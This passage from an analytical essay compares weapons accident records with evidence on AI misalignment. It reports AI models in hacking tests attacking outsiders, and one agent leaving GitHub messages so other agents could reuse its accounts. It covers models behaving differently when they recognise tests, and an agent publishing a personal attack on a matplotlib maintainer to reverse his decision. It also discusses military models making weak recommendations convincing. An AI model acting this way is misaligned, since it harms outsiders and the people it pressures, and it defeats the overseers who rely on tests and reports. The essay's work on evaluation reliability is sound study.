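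Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But its victims were outsiders, and AISI's staff could read its plans in its recorded reasoning, so this was not a clear case of a model deceiving its overseers. In a modest form of resource-seeking, one agent left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. But no agent tried to break out of its isolated test machine, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

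### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would do the same. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons that models gave when they didn't:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
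| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have behaved worse if attacking had been easier. Opus 5.5's record looks better. Anthropic thinks its newer models may attack less because of improved training, but AISI can't rule out that they attack less because they recognise the test more often.

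That concern extends beyond AISI's challenges. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

A model may behave unusually well if it recognises a test of its alignment, but it may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overestimate what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, so such suspicions probably had little effect on its 60%.

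A weapon that can't deceive gives little reassurance that a general AI won't, and a passed safety test gives little more if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model always passes, while an unsafe one passes only when it recognises the test, which is 90% of the time. A pass is then only about 1.1 times (1 / 0.9) as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research in its tests, but cautioned that awareness of the tests might have affected the models' behaviour.

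At least one example comes from outside a test. Anthropic reports that a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get the decision reversed. It had apparently identified the person blocking its work and tried to put pressure on him, which a Patriot missile system could not do. But a single incident can't show how often agents behave like this.

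### What the weapons record leaves out

The public record is a poor sample even of the failures that weapons can have. It contains only a few well-documented accidents, so a single new investigation could change the apparent pattern. It also lacks a count of the times nothing went wrong.

AI companies can sometimes supply such a count. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for hacking tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The company later found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four but nothing else as serious.

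These numbers give very different rates, depending on what one counts:

| What is counted | Incidents or affected runs | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mythos 5's runs in the AISI tests | 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |

The first rate is low partly because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which a model had no internet access and could not have attacked anyone. The last rate comes from a hard test of one model with its filters off. Neither is a good estimate for ordinary use, but outsiders can see what each one measures.

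For most weapons, nobody outside the armed forces can calculate an accident rate, even a misleading one. If a weapon has had no accidents in n independent uses, its accident rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% after 300 uses and 0.01% after 30,000. No public source gives n for drones that choose their own targets, so the lack of a confirmed error doesn't limit how high their error rate could be. The number of errors is also uncertain, because it is hard to prove that a drone was acting autonomously.

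Secrecy also distorts the record. Armed forces have good reason to hide how a weapon identifies its targets, since an enemy could use that knowledge to evade it, but investigators need the same information to tell whether a wrong criterion caused an accident. Armed forces can more easily disclose that a transponder failed or a captain made a poor decision. Misalignment may therefore be underrepresented even among well-known accidents. Inquiries that look for someone to blame add to this bias, because military boards tend not to examine a system's design, as *Machine Failing* noted.

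AISI could return to the same point in the attack and run it again with one fact changed, which weapon investigators cannot do. No board could put the crew that shot down the Tornado back at their screens 25 times with a different warning. Investigators can therefore learn more about causes from one attack on a software project than from several shootdowns. But much of AISI's evidence is the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not accurately reflect what produced its behaviour.

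### General models inside military systems

The weapons record could become more informative as general models enter military systems. Claude was reportedly already part of the Maven Smart System when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. A model in that role doesn't fire weapons, but it can write summaries and recommendations for the officers who decide whether to fire. If its developers trained it on officers' ratings, it could learn to make weak recommendations convincing, as the models trained on human approval did with wrong answers. Because officers tend to over-trust machines, they would be easier to deceive.

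A model like Mythos 5 could also treat a real operation as an exercise. Armed forces rehearse attacks with simulated targets, so a military model would often encounter both and would have more reason to confuse them than Mythos 5 had on GitHub. In 1979 American warning computers made the opposite mistake and reported an exercise tape as a real Soviet attack. Engineers could label each operation as real or simulated, but the British replays suggest that labels would help most at the start of a task and that some models might ignore them once an attack was under way.

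Testing before deployment would become less dependable as well. The Pentagon's senior reviews rely on tests being a reasonable guide to how a weapon will behave in the field. Tests can mislead if an image recogniser later encounters unfamiliar snow, but engineers can collect snowy pictures and test again. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

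A clean record would then be some evidence against deception, because n would no longer be zero. The strength of that evidence would depend on q, which would depend on whether armed forces kept full logs and let independent investigators replay suspicious cases. Much of that material would be classified. An inquiry into a bad strike might also have to rely partly on the model's explanation of why it had recommended the target.
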